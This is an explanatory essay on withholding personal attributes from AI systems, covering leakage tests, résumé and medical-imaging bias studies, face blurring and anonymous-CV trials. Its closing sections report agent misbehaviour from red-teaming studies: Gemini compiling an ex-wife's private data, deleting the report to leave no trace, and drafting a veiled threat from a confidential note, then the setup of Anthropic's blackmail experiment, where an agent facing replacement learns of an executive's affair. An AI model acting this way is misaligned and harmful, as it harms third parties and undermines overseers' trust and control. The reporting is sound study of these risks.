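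Another test used a robot that had to go to a particular object. When the robot exported the object's label, an attacker could simply read it, scoring 1.000. When the robot instead worked out where the object was and exported only the region, the attacker's score fell to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. But this hid only the robot's target. Attackers could still infer the type of room (0.644) and the presence of private objects (0.913) exactly as well as before, because the layout revealed them.

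For collision checking, Xu and Ayday removed the labels from obstacles and exported only their positions and sizes. Attackers could still identify the type of object with a score of 0.704, compared with less than 0.002 for guessing. Rounding the measurements to one decimal place lowered the attackers' score to 0.556, but it also made collision checking less accurate, reducing its F1 from 1 to 0.950. Even after rounding, attackers still inferred the type of room perfectly.

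### When a system has reason to use a proxy

An attribute can be recoverable without affecting any decision. For example, a screening model's inputs might be enough to infer that an applicant is left-handed, even if the model never uses that fact. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a way to identify which attributes an optimised system has an incentive to use.

In their terms, a system responds to an attribute if changing the attribute, along with everything that change affects, would alter the system's decision in at least some case. There is a response incentive on the attribute if every optimal way of making the decision responds to it. The attribute does not have to be one of the system's inputs.

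A designer can use a diagram to check for a possible response incentive. The designer draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and from each input to the decision, then erases an input's arrow to the decision if that input adds nothing useful once the system has the others. If a path of arrows still leads from the attribute to the decision, the system may have a response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school but not their race. They assume that race influences which school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grades, and that gender has no effect on grades. An optimal model ignores gender, but its predictions still depend on race because it uses the school to make them more accurate. Removing the gender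 field while keeping the school would not change this.

Removing the school from the inputs ends the response incentive but makes the model's predictions less accurate. Race added nothing to those predictions while the model had the school, but without the school, race would improve them. So would any other input that correlates with race, such as a postcode the university had overlooked. A designer who removes one proxy should therefore repeat the leakage test on the remaining inputs.

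A decision is counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had the person's race or gender been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is a response incentive on such an attribute, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. An employer or university could then get a fair system only by accepting a less accurate one or by changing the system's inputs or goal.

The method requires the designer to know what causes what, and it shows whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. It also describes optimal systems, while real models can respond to an attribute even when using it doesn't improve their performance, because of a chance pattern or a stereotype in their training data. The designer therefore needs to test the decisions as well by changing the attribute or a proxy and checking whether the outcome changes, as hiring audits do with names.

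### Résumés without names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, ran both kinds of test on résumés. They took 100 real job advertisements from Singapore, none of which required a particular language, and had a language model write one neutral résumé for each. They made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, school or professional activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. With the neutral originals, this came to 4,100 résumés. All résumés for the same job had identical qualifications, and none of the 4,100 included a name.

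Language models had little trouble inferring who the candidates were meant to be. Across the models tested, macro-F1 was between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. To find out which details mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one category at a time and had Gemini 3 Flash guess again:

| What the résumé still included | Ethnicity (macro-F1) | Gender (macro-F1) |
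|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None of these | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly, and the score fell sharply when they were removed. But Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, after everything else, so the result doesn't show that an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the language line. A résumé that mentions volunteering at a mosque or playing in a kompang ensemble, a traditional Malay drum group, would probably still identify a Malay candidate.

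Inferring gender depended on combining several weaker cues. If each cue points to the right gender 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three cues is right 78% of the time and a vote of nine is right 90% of the time. An employer who checked each line of a résumé separately might find every line acceptable, even though the lines together can indicate gender.

The cues were also associated with different outcomes. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each altered résumé with its neutral original and score every résumé out of 100. A fair model should favour no group in either test. In the comparisons, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. In the scoring, the rates at which those groups received the top score for a job differed by an average of 6.3 points. Résumés associated with Chinese men ranked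 highest overall in both tests. Those associated with Indian candidates came last in the comparisons, and those associated with Malay women came last in the scoring. Asking for a short explanation before the decision raised both average gaps to 7.2 points, although the effect varied a lot between models.

Some activities, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to a job because they may suggest technical ability. But four of the models also compared résumés that differed only in the stated language, and all four chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. A perfectly optimised screener would not show this preference for jobs that didn't require the language, so it probably came from the models' training rather than from a useful proxy.

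This study used stereotypes as cues, chosen to be recognisable. Human volunteers who read the full résumés also identified gender and ethnicity almost perfectly. Real applicants mix their interests more, so their résumés would probably reveal less. The gaps therefore show how easily the models can go wrong rather than how much discrimination happens in practice.

### Gender in neutralised German text

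*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) used résumés with no obvious cues of this kind. The researchers took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and paired each with 40 names, split evenly between men's and women's names and between German and Turkish ones. Language models then turned each pair into a résumé. The researchers deleted the names and neutralised gendered words, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They then trained a simple classifier, which weighed only individual words, to predict the gender of the deleted name, and tested it on profiles it had not trained on.

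The classifier was right 82.5% of the time on résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difference came from one word choice. All three models tended to use *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, in résumés written for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* for men. The researchers had merged those two words into a single form, but this still differed from *Fachkraft*.

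The profiles contained no gender, so the leak arose because the writing model received the name. Deleting the name afterwards was too late to prevent it. When one model summarises or tidies up a person's data before another model makes a decision, the designer has to withhold the attribute from the first model as well. Applicants can do the same by leaving their names out when they ask a chatbot for help with a résumé.

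The classifier predicted ethnicity with 50% to 57% accuracy, little better than guessing. Since it only counted words, a stronger attacker might do better. Leininger and colleagues stress that recovering gender is not evidence that an employer would discriminate, and they didn't test any hiring decisions.

### Traits that people can't detect in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists normally can't do. The networks predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

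The obvious explanations didn't account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached only about 0.65. A hospital also couldn't prevent the inference by covering one part of the image, because in most cases networks did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They still did better than chance when the images were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but images blurred that much would be of little use to a doctor.

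Later work has partly explained and clarified the result. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and reports that the model encoded demographic information beyond human levels. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray contribute a lot to detecting race. The paper also reports that models trained to diagnose a disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The diagnostic models may therefore make little use of race, even though they could.

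In November, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested both questions on the same models in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They removed sex, race and age from the numbers a model computes for each chest X-ray, using a linear method similar to the edit Karvonen and Marks applied to hiring models. The AUC for sex then fell from 0.998 to 0.683 for a linear attacker, which predicts sex from a weighted sum of those numbers, but a small neural network still reached 0.994.

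Suppose every man's scan has exactly one of two features, and every woman's scan has either both or neither. If each feature is equally common in both sexes, a linear edit has nothing to remove, but a network that considers the two features together can still tell the sexes apart every time. Anyone who relies on a linear edit should therefore test it with a nonlinear attacker.

The edit was incomplete, but it still changed the models' decisions. Before the edit, one model wrongly labeled sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. The edit reduced this gap to 5.4 points, though the gap shrank much less in another model. For sex, the gap was close to zero all along, even though sex could be recovered almost perfectly. How much information a model contains about an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how unequally it treats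 people.

### Traits in everyday videos

Personal attributes can also be inferred from videos in which the person barely appears. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China, who had already posted them online. Vision-language models and human volunteers tried to infer seven facts about each video's maker, including gender, age, income and occupation. For one video, a model guessed that the maker was a female student, partly because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water.

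Zhang and colleagues call the models' ability superhuman, but the comparison favors the models because they could decline to answer. The most accurate model on occupation scored 76.9%, compared with 29.9% for people, but it answered only 3.5% of the time. Qwen-VL-Max is a fairer comparison because it answered about three-quarters of the questions on gender and occupation. When it answered, it was right about gender 79% of the time and occupation 35% of the time, compared with 67% and 30% for people. On age it did worse than people, at 50% against 56%. A leakage test should therefore report how often the attacker answers as well as how often it is right. Even when the answer rate is low, the few people whom the attacker identifies with confidence are still at risk.

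These models are now old, and a current attacker would probably do better. Prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis gave more accurate answers on the harder traits, so a designer should try several prompts before concluding that a model can't infer something. Asking the model which objects it used is less helpful. When Zhang and colleagues hid those objects and reran the test, they found that some often-cited ones, such as phones, had made the guesses worse.

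### Missed and reconstructed faces

For faces, the first step is to count how many the software fails to cover. On Buettner and colleagues' own driving recordings, their program covered 97.1% of faces. EgoBlur, a tool developed for recordings from head-worn cameras, covered 42.7% at its default setting and 59.9% at a more sensitive one. The comparison favours their program because they had adjusted it on those recordings, but EgoBlur's results show how badly a tool can do on pictures unlike those it was built for.

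A few missed faces can account for most of the successful matches. On a public set of driving images, Buettner and colleagues gave a face recogniser 1,136 faces after strong blurring and had it search for the matching originals. It found 37 (3.3%). Of these, 20 came from the 23 faces that the blurring program had failed to cover, so a test that used only successfully blurred faces would have missed them. The strength of the blur also matters, because the recogniser matched 57.0% of faces when the blur was light.

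Another of their tests shows why an attacker should also try the unprotected data. They matched faces from their own recordings against pictures of the same people five frames later. The recogniser was right only 18.6% of the time with the original faces, because they were small and badly aligned, so its 2.5% success rate after blurring is less reassuring. A better recogniser might have identified more faces in both cases.

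AI tools can also turn a blurred face into a sharp one. In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (2026), human rights researchers anlen and Ivens describe running a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial tools. The tools produced plausible faces. The researchers don't claim that these were the children's real faces, but the generated faces suggested an age, a gender and an ethnicity.

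By the data-processing inequality, a sharpened face can't contain more information about the child than the blurred picture did. The tool fills in the rest from what it has learned about other people's faces. The result may be close to the child's real face if the blur left a lot of information, but it is mostly invented if the blur left very little. An invented face can do a different kind of harm if someone runs it through a search engine and accuses whoever it matches.

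The experts whom anlen and Ivens consulted could not promise that any blur would stay irreversible, and recommended solid blocks instead. Since 2024, Human Rights Watch, where Ivens works, has avoided recording the faces of people who need anonymity by filming them from behind or filming only their shadows.

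## Whether withholding attributes makes treatment fairer

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or disability. A system can't discriminate in this way if it never receives an applicant's ethnicity and nothing else in its input reveals it. Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity then produce the same input, so any difference in their results is due to chance. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed that telling a model to ignore the attribute is less reliable than withholding it.

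Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group without good reason. For example, rejecting everyone with a gap in their work history may exclude more women than men, whether or not the employer knows anyone's sex. Withholding an attribute does not prevent this kind of discrimination and can make it worse. The overall effect on fairness therefore depends on how much direct discrimination the system would otherwise commit and whether the attribute would have helped some people.

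### Robots that received people's traits

Early language models responded strongly to stated traits. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested two models that are now long out of date, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B. They used an established method of controlling robots, in which software gives the model an unfinished sentence and a list of possible actions, and the robot takes the action that the model rates as the most likely ending. The researchers changed only the description of the person in the sentence, such as "a blind person" or "a German person".

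Changing the description changed several kinds of decision:

- **Trust.** GPT-3.5 gave low trust as a work partner to people described as blind, mute or paralysed.
- **Distance.** GPT-3.5 predicted that autistic people would want the robot to stand far away. Mistral predicted the same for Jewish people and atheists.
- **Security.** Mistral put the probability that a Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern person was "high risk" at 0.7 or more.
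- **Rescue.** Both models tended to give low priority to socially dominant groups. GPT-3.5 did so for white, able-bodied and cisgender people, among others.

Wording also affected GPT-3.5's predictions. It predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same people.

These tests probably exaggerate how much the trait would affect a working robot's behavior. The sentences contained no other information about the person, so the trait was the only thing that could change the answer. A real rescue robot would also have information about who was injured or trapped. Another limitation is that the researchers measured the models' text predictions and did not run a physical robot.

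Still, a designer could prevent all of these differences by sending the model only "a person". The drawback would be clearest in the rescue task. Azeem and colleagues regard most of the rescue results as positive, because disabled people and some minorities are more vulnerable in disasters. A robot that receives only "a person" can't prioritize a wheelchair user who is unable to take the stairs.

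### How large the differences are now

Recent tests have found much smaller effects, although they mostly use names instead of stated traits. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients for *AgentFairBench*. They gave each profile six names in turn, chosen to suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. Three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions about the profiles in June and August 2026. Each decision came from a single prompt and the models ran no tools, although the benchmark describes them as agents.

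A language model may score the same profile differently each time, so an audit has to separate the effect of the name from this noise. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues ran one profile twice and treated the difference between the two scores as the noise level. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups was about 2.4 times the noise level, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity.

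They later realised that the comparison was wrong, and an example with dice shows why. If someone rolls two fair dice, the numbers differ by 1.9 on average. If they roll six, the average difference between the highest and lowest is 4.1. The gap grows even though none of the dice are biased, because more dice give more chances of an extreme number.

The same thing happens with scores. Suppose a model's scores for one profile vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and follow a bell curve. Statisticians have worked out the average gap between the highest and lowest of any number of draws:

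- for two runs, 1.128 × 4 = 4.5 points
- for six runs, 2.534 × 4 = 10.1 points

The six-run gap would be about 2.25 times as large even if the names had no effect, so the comparison itself produced almost all of the 2.4 in the earlier draft.

The corrected method compares the gap between the six groups with the gap that six runs of the same profile would produce by chance. Of the study's 34 combinations of model, decision type and prompt, 23 had noise stable enough for this comparison. The median ratio of the first gap to the second was 0.88, so changing the name typically spread the scores no more than rerunning the same profile. The ratio was clearly above 1 in two cases, both from Llama, but the groups didn't rank in a consistent order and the noise estimates were unreliable.

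A gap-based test can miss a small but consistent effect, such as one group losing two points on every profile while the scores vary by ten. Morla and colleagues therefore also shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled group averages were as far apart as the real ones. Four of the 34 combinations, all in hiring, showed statistically significant differences after they corrected for the number of tests. In those four, the variation between groups was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the noise standard deviation, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. Names suggesting white men had the lowest average in all four.

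Even a small shift can matter to applicants near a cut-off. In one of the four cases, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. That fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. But each percentage came from only 24 profiles scored twice, so the gap was between 24 and 31 advances out of 48. No other combination fell below the threshold.

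The direction of the effect is also uncertain. With Haiku, Black men's names came lowest, and by a larger margin (4.5 points), though this result narrowly missed significance. The study used only five names per group, and names also suggest social class. It found no significant differences in lending or triage, but tested only 12 profiles and two models for each.

AgentFairBench's profiles also contained fairly little detail. Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts produced substantial gaps in the same direction. The models in Tan and colleagues' study of Singaporean résumés, however, favoured those associated with Chinese men. A designer therefore can't assume that bias will be small, or know in advance whom it will favour. Withholding names would remove the differences that names cause in either direction, but it would not have reduced the gaps in the Singaporean study, because those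 résumés had no names.

### Everyday decisions

Most audits examine decisions with obvious stakes, such as hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) looked for bias in ordinary activities, such as ordering lunch or looking after a feverish child. GPT-5.4 played 20 invented characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups and chose between two actions. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 situations.

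In one case, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. Across 20 situations that involved a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. A habit of choosing informal channels could do harm over time, because an assistant that phones a clinic instead of booking online, or texts a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaves its user with fewer records to support a later complaint.

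The total of 506 is a poor measure of how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. They tried 804 pairings of an activity with a type of group. When a situation showed no significant difference, they could have the model write another, up to three times. But chance explains only part of the total. If the groups never really differed, four attempts with a 5% false-positive rate would produce a significant difference in about 19% of pairings, or roughly 150. Two other models also reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 situations the researchers reran.

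The study is only indirect evidence about third parties, because the model played members of each group rather than making decisions about them. It does suggest that a model can associate a stated trait with a set of habits. In almost half of the situations, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, despite having different backgrounds and personalities. An assistant that learns a colleague's ethnicity from an email might make similar assumptions about how to contact them, but the study didn't test that.

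Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which cases most deserved a review. They made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, and when different participants saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time. Some dismissed a difference because it matched their stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger appeared. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was fitting. Asking people to review a system's decisions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the differences.

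### When anonymous résumés hurt minority candidates

Withholding an attribute can also take away help a person would have received. France passed a law in 2006 requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. In 2009 the public employment service began offering anonymous résumés to firms that volunteered. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised trial of the scheme.

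J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, describes the procedure in its summary *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. Staff at the employment service chose suitable applicants for each job. A random draw then determined whether the firm received ordinary résumés or ones without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates. They counted candidates as minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods.

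Firms interviewed minority candidates at a rate 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and about 13 points below when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews as before, but fewer of them went to minority candidates.

The researchers' explanation is that the firms that took part, about 62% of those invited, tended to be more willing to interview minority candidates in the first place. When these firms could tell that a candidate came from a disadvantaged background, they seem to have made allowances for gaps in the candidate's work history. Anonymous résumés hid the background but still showed the gaps, which were more common among minority candidates.

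Suppose employers normally interview 30% of candidates with an unbroken work history and 5% of those with a gap. One-fifth of majority candidates and three-fifths of minority candidates have a gap. When employers can identify minority candidates, a sympathetic employer overlooks many of their gaps and interviews 20% of those who have one, while a hostile employer interviews minority candidates at half the normal rates.

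| | Majority candidates interviewed | Minority candidates interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic employer, ordinary résumés | 25% | 24% |
| Hostile employer, ordinary résumés | 25% | 7.5% |
| Either employer, anonymous résumés | 25% | 15% |

Anonymity gives minority candidates the same 15% chance with both employers. This doubles their chances with the hostile employer and cuts them by more than a third with the sympathetic one. The French trial mostly measured the second effect, because hostile firms had little reason to volunteer. The government abandoned the policy in 2015, but J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out that a compulsory scheme might have had quite different results.

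An employer considering anonymous résumés for an AI screener therefore needs to know how the model treats names now. If it favours minority candidates, as several models did in the American-style tests, hiding names will probably reduce how many of them it selects. Whether that is unfair depends on why it favours them. A model that makes allowances for a gap in someone's work history is doing something like what the French firms did, but one that adds two points for the name alone is discriminating.

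Anonymity may also change who applies. In an online experiment reported in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026), people played recruiters or candidates for a coding task. Hiding gender and age increased applications from groups that don't fit the stereotype of a coder. The French trial couldn't have detected such a benefit, because the employment service chose the applicants before the random draw.

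### When a missing record means something different

Liang and colleagues' work on the fairness-accuracy frontier showed that banning the use of group identity can, in theory, leave every group worse off. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a medical case in which leaving out race mainly disadvantaged Black patients. The case involves predictions of colorectal cancer risk that doctors could use to decide whom to screen. A family history of the disease normally raises the predicted risk, but some patients' family histories are less complete than others'.

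Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In each group, 200 people have a family history of cancer and a true cancer risk of 10%, and the other 800 have a true risk of 2%. The clinic has recorded all 200 family histories in group A but only 50 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Family history recorded | 20 cancers among 200 people (10%) | 5 cancers among 50 people (10%) |
| No family history recorded | 16 cancers among 800 people (2.0%) | 31 cancers among 950 people (3.3%) |

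Having no recorded family history is less reassuring in group B, because 150 of the 950 people there without a record do have a family history that nobody wrote down. A model that doesn't receive each person's group has to give everyone without a record the same risk, which is 47 cancers among 1,750 people, or 2.7%. That is too high for group A and too low for group B.

If the clinic screens everyone whose predicted risk is at least 3%, the model without group information selects only people with a recorded history. Screening reaches 20 of the 36 people in group A who will develop cancer, but only 5 of the 36 in group B. A model with group information would also select the other 950 people in group B, so screening would reach all 36. This is expensive, since most of those 950 people don't need screening, but it no longer penalises group B for its poor records.

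Zink and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. Among white participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years. Among Black participants, a reported family history made no measurable difference to the odds. Black participants also reported a family history less often (5.9% versus 8.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5% versus 1.3%). This suggests that many Black participants had relatives whose illness they didn't know about.

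The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample but only 66.1% of the half that this model rated most at risk. Adding race raised that share to 74.4%, so more Black participants would probably have been offered screening.

AUC, the usual accuracy measure, barely changed. For Black participants it rose from 0.608 to 0.611, which is still a weak prediction. AUC within a group depends only on how the model ranks its members against each other. Raising every Black participant's predicted risk by the same proportion wouldn't change that ranking, but it would move them up relative to white participants. A designer who checked only the AUC for each group would have concluded that leaving out race made almost no difference.

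Including race does not always help the group concerned. Until 2021, the standard American equation for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant. Zink and colleagues also warn that adjusting for race can backfire if a model learns from biased outcomes, such as who received treatment instead of who was ill. In their data, race probably also stood in for causes other than incomplete family histories, such as poorer access to care. Their result held up when they tested whether education, income and insurance explained it.

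### Withholding can also hide discrimination

The researchers could detect the harm in the French trial and in the cancer model only because they had data on people's backgrounds. Suppose an employer receives applications from 500 men and 500 women, invites 200 people to interview and then deletes the record of each applicant's sex. The overall invitation rate would be 20% whether the employer had invited 100 men and 100 women or 150 men and 50 women. In the second case, women were a third as likely as men to be invited, but no one could tell this from the remaining records.

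US government agencies have run into this problem on a large scale. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires them to collect only the personal information they need for their legal functions, and Stanford HAI's *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023) describes the consequences. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to check whether their programmes treated groups equally (President Trump has since revoked the order). Of 25 agencies, 21 reported substantial problems with the data they needed. The brief recommends allowing agencies to collect demographic data securely for these checks.

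Sony AI's *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'* (2023), by AI ethics researcher Alice Xiang, describes a related problem for cameras. People may want an AI system not to see them, but they also don't want it to mis-see them, for example by mistaking them for someone else. Staying out of the data doesn't protect them from being mis-seen. Facial recognition has been less reliable for people of colour, and police have used it on them anyway. A society could solve that problem by banning police facial recognition, but it would still want cars to detect pedestrians. Pedestrians don't benefit from staying out of the data if the car's developer then has too few pictures of people like them to test whether the car detects them.

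Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, argue that complete anonymity prevents both discrimination and its proof. They imagine AI agents that shop on people's behalf, using the agent's own account, a single-use card and a parcel locker. A retailer that can't tell who the buyer is can't charge some groups more. But a buyer who suspects unfair treatment would find it almost impossible to win a case in the United States:

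- To prove direct discrimination, the buyer usually has to identify a similar customer from another group whom the retailer treated better. All the other customers are anonymous too.
- To prove indirect discrimination, the buyer needs outcomes broken down by group. The retailer has no such figures.
- Courts dismiss complaints that lack specific facts before the buyer can demand the retailer's records. The buyer therefore needs evidence to start the case that could produce the evidence.

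If anonymity is complete, there is no direct discrimination to prove, so losing the proof matters less, though indirect discrimination remains possible. Partial anonymity is more worrying, because an employer that deletes ethnicity but leaves proxies in place may have a discriminatory model and no record that would reveal it. Mukherjee and Chang accept that their argument depends on complete anonymity, which a delivery address or a buyer's device settings could defeat. They also expect richer people to get the best agents first, so retailers could still profile poorer customers.

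### Letting only the auditor have the attributes

The usual reply is that an auditor can hold attributes the deciding system never receives. In the French trial, for example, firms received anonymous résumés, while the researchers kept separate information about the candidates and compared the results.

An employer could do something similar with a screening model. Applicants would state their ethnicity and sex on a separate, voluntary form, which would go to an auditor under a code number. The model would score the résumés without the form. The employer would send the auditor a list of codes and decisions, and the auditor would send back only the selection rate for each group. Xiang's article also lists trusted third parties as one possible solution. For disputes about anonymous shopping, Mukherjee and Chang suggest that agent providers keep records that only a court order can release.

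Someone still has to hold the sensitive data, which creates a privacy risk. Some applicants will decline to fill in the form, and if they differ from those who do, the figures will be misleading. The auditor should avoid reporting rates for very small groups, since a rate for two people may reveal what happened to each of them. In the EU, the AI Act's limits on sharing such data may rule out an outside auditor.

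An employer can avoid collecting real applicants' attributes by testing the model on invented profiles, as AgentFairBench does. This is cheap and carries almost no privacy risk, so employers have little reason to skip it. But it only detects responses to cues the tester thought to change, such as names, languages or clubs. Invented profiles also can't show how real groups of applicants fare, because that depends on how their résumés differ. The French researchers would not have found the effect of work gaps by swapping names on otherwise identical résumés.

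Fairness to bystanders is harder to audit because they never fill in a form stating their traits. If a camera maker guessed passers-by's ethnicity from their faces, it would create the data it meant to avoid, and the guesses would often be wrong. A better option is to pay volunteers who state their own traits, record them with consent, and test the system on those recordings. In November 2025, Sony AI introduced FHIBE, a consent-based dataset for testing computer vision.

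An auditor can sometimes close a gap without giving the model the attribute. The French firms could have asked every candidate to explain any break in their work history, which would have supplied the missing context without revealing anyone's origins. A clinic could put more effort into recording family histories. In the invented example, complete records for group B would make the two groups identical, so the group label would no longer improve the model's predictions. Until the clinic has those records, though, a model without the label will keep underestimating group B's risk.

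## Whether withholding attributes limits misuse and misaligned behaviour

A system can treat people unfairly without anyone intending it, but a user can also harm third parties deliberately, as can a system that pursues goals its designer never intended. Withholding attributes can help prevent both kinds of deliberate harm, but only if the harm depends on the attribute and the user or system can't easily get it another way.

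### The Harvard glasses demonstration

In 2024, Kashif Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man said he recognised him and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask how the man knew him. According to WBUR (2025), he found out a month later from a viral video showing glasses that two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, had linked to the face-search service PimEyes, a language model and public databases.

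404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes software that automatically finds a stranger's name, phone number and home address from their face. Collins adds that the students who built it approached several people and confirmed the details in conversation. They never released the software. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab reports that they instead published advice on how people can remove themselves from the databases the software used.

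In Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*, Nguyen explains that the Meta glasses streamed video to Instagram and a computer program monitored the stream. Meta's assistant was not involved, so withholding faces from it would have made no difference.

Blurring faces inside the smart glasses, before any app received the video, would have prevented the system from capturing faces through them. But Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024) point out in *I-XRAY* that any hidden camera or discreet phone picture would have worked too, and they consider their system just as dangerous without the glasses.

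Leaving out a feature could prevent most misuse even if it didn't stop the most dangerous users. A determined stalker might build a tool to replace it, but many more people would misuse a feature that took no effort. Collins reports that Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than 7 million pairs of the glasses in 2025. As an invented example, suppose one wearer in 10,000 would build a tool like the students', while one in 100 would misuse a built-in button. Among 7 million wearers, 700 would build the tool and 70,000 would misuse the button.

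The service that supplies the name can block misuse whichever camera took the photo. PimEyes told Biometric Update that it had banned the students' accounts, but a ban only stops accounts the company has caught, and other face-search services exist. People can also remove their own faces from a database, which protects them from any camera that relies on it, but each person has to do this separately for each service.

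People can be harmed without being identified by name. Collins describes a Manhattan restaurant worker who discovered that a video a customer had filmed of him through Meta glasses had more than two million views on TikTok. He was so uncomfortable that he stopped working front-of-house. Leaving face recognition out of the glasses did not protect him, but blurring his face in the recording might have helped.

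### When the user has an agent do the searching

An AI agent can also find damaging information for a user who would not have found it alone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) looked for such failures in simulated workplaces and homes. In one transcript, a man asks Gemini 3.1 Pro to search old folders that his ex-wife had left synced to his laptop, and to summarise anything useful for their settlement without mentioning the source. Gemini notes the ethical problem in its reasoning but then compiles her finances and medical liabilities. When he later asks it to leave no trace, it deletes the report and clears the outbox.

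In another transcript, a board member wants a colleague, Raj, to vote her way on a pay package. Gemini finds a confidential personnel note about an inquiry into Raj's undisclosed relationship with someone who had reported to him. The note forbids any use in governance discussions, but Gemini drafts a veiled threat and tells the board member she has "immense leverage".

If the agent's search had excluded the personnel folder, it could not have offered the user that leverage. The note's own restriction, in effect an instruction to ignore the information, did not prevent this. But the folder was on a computer the user controlled, so she might have opened it herself. Withholding a file from the agent protects Raj fully only if the user can't open it either. These are single transcripts from a search for bad behaviour, so they don't show how often Gemini would do this.

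### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence on harm by the system itself comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the system's instructions told it to serve American interests. Alex then found two things in the emails:

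- Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals.
- Kyle was having an affair.

Nobody told the models to use the affair, but the researchers closed off the alternatives because they wanted to study one kind of misbehaviour. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

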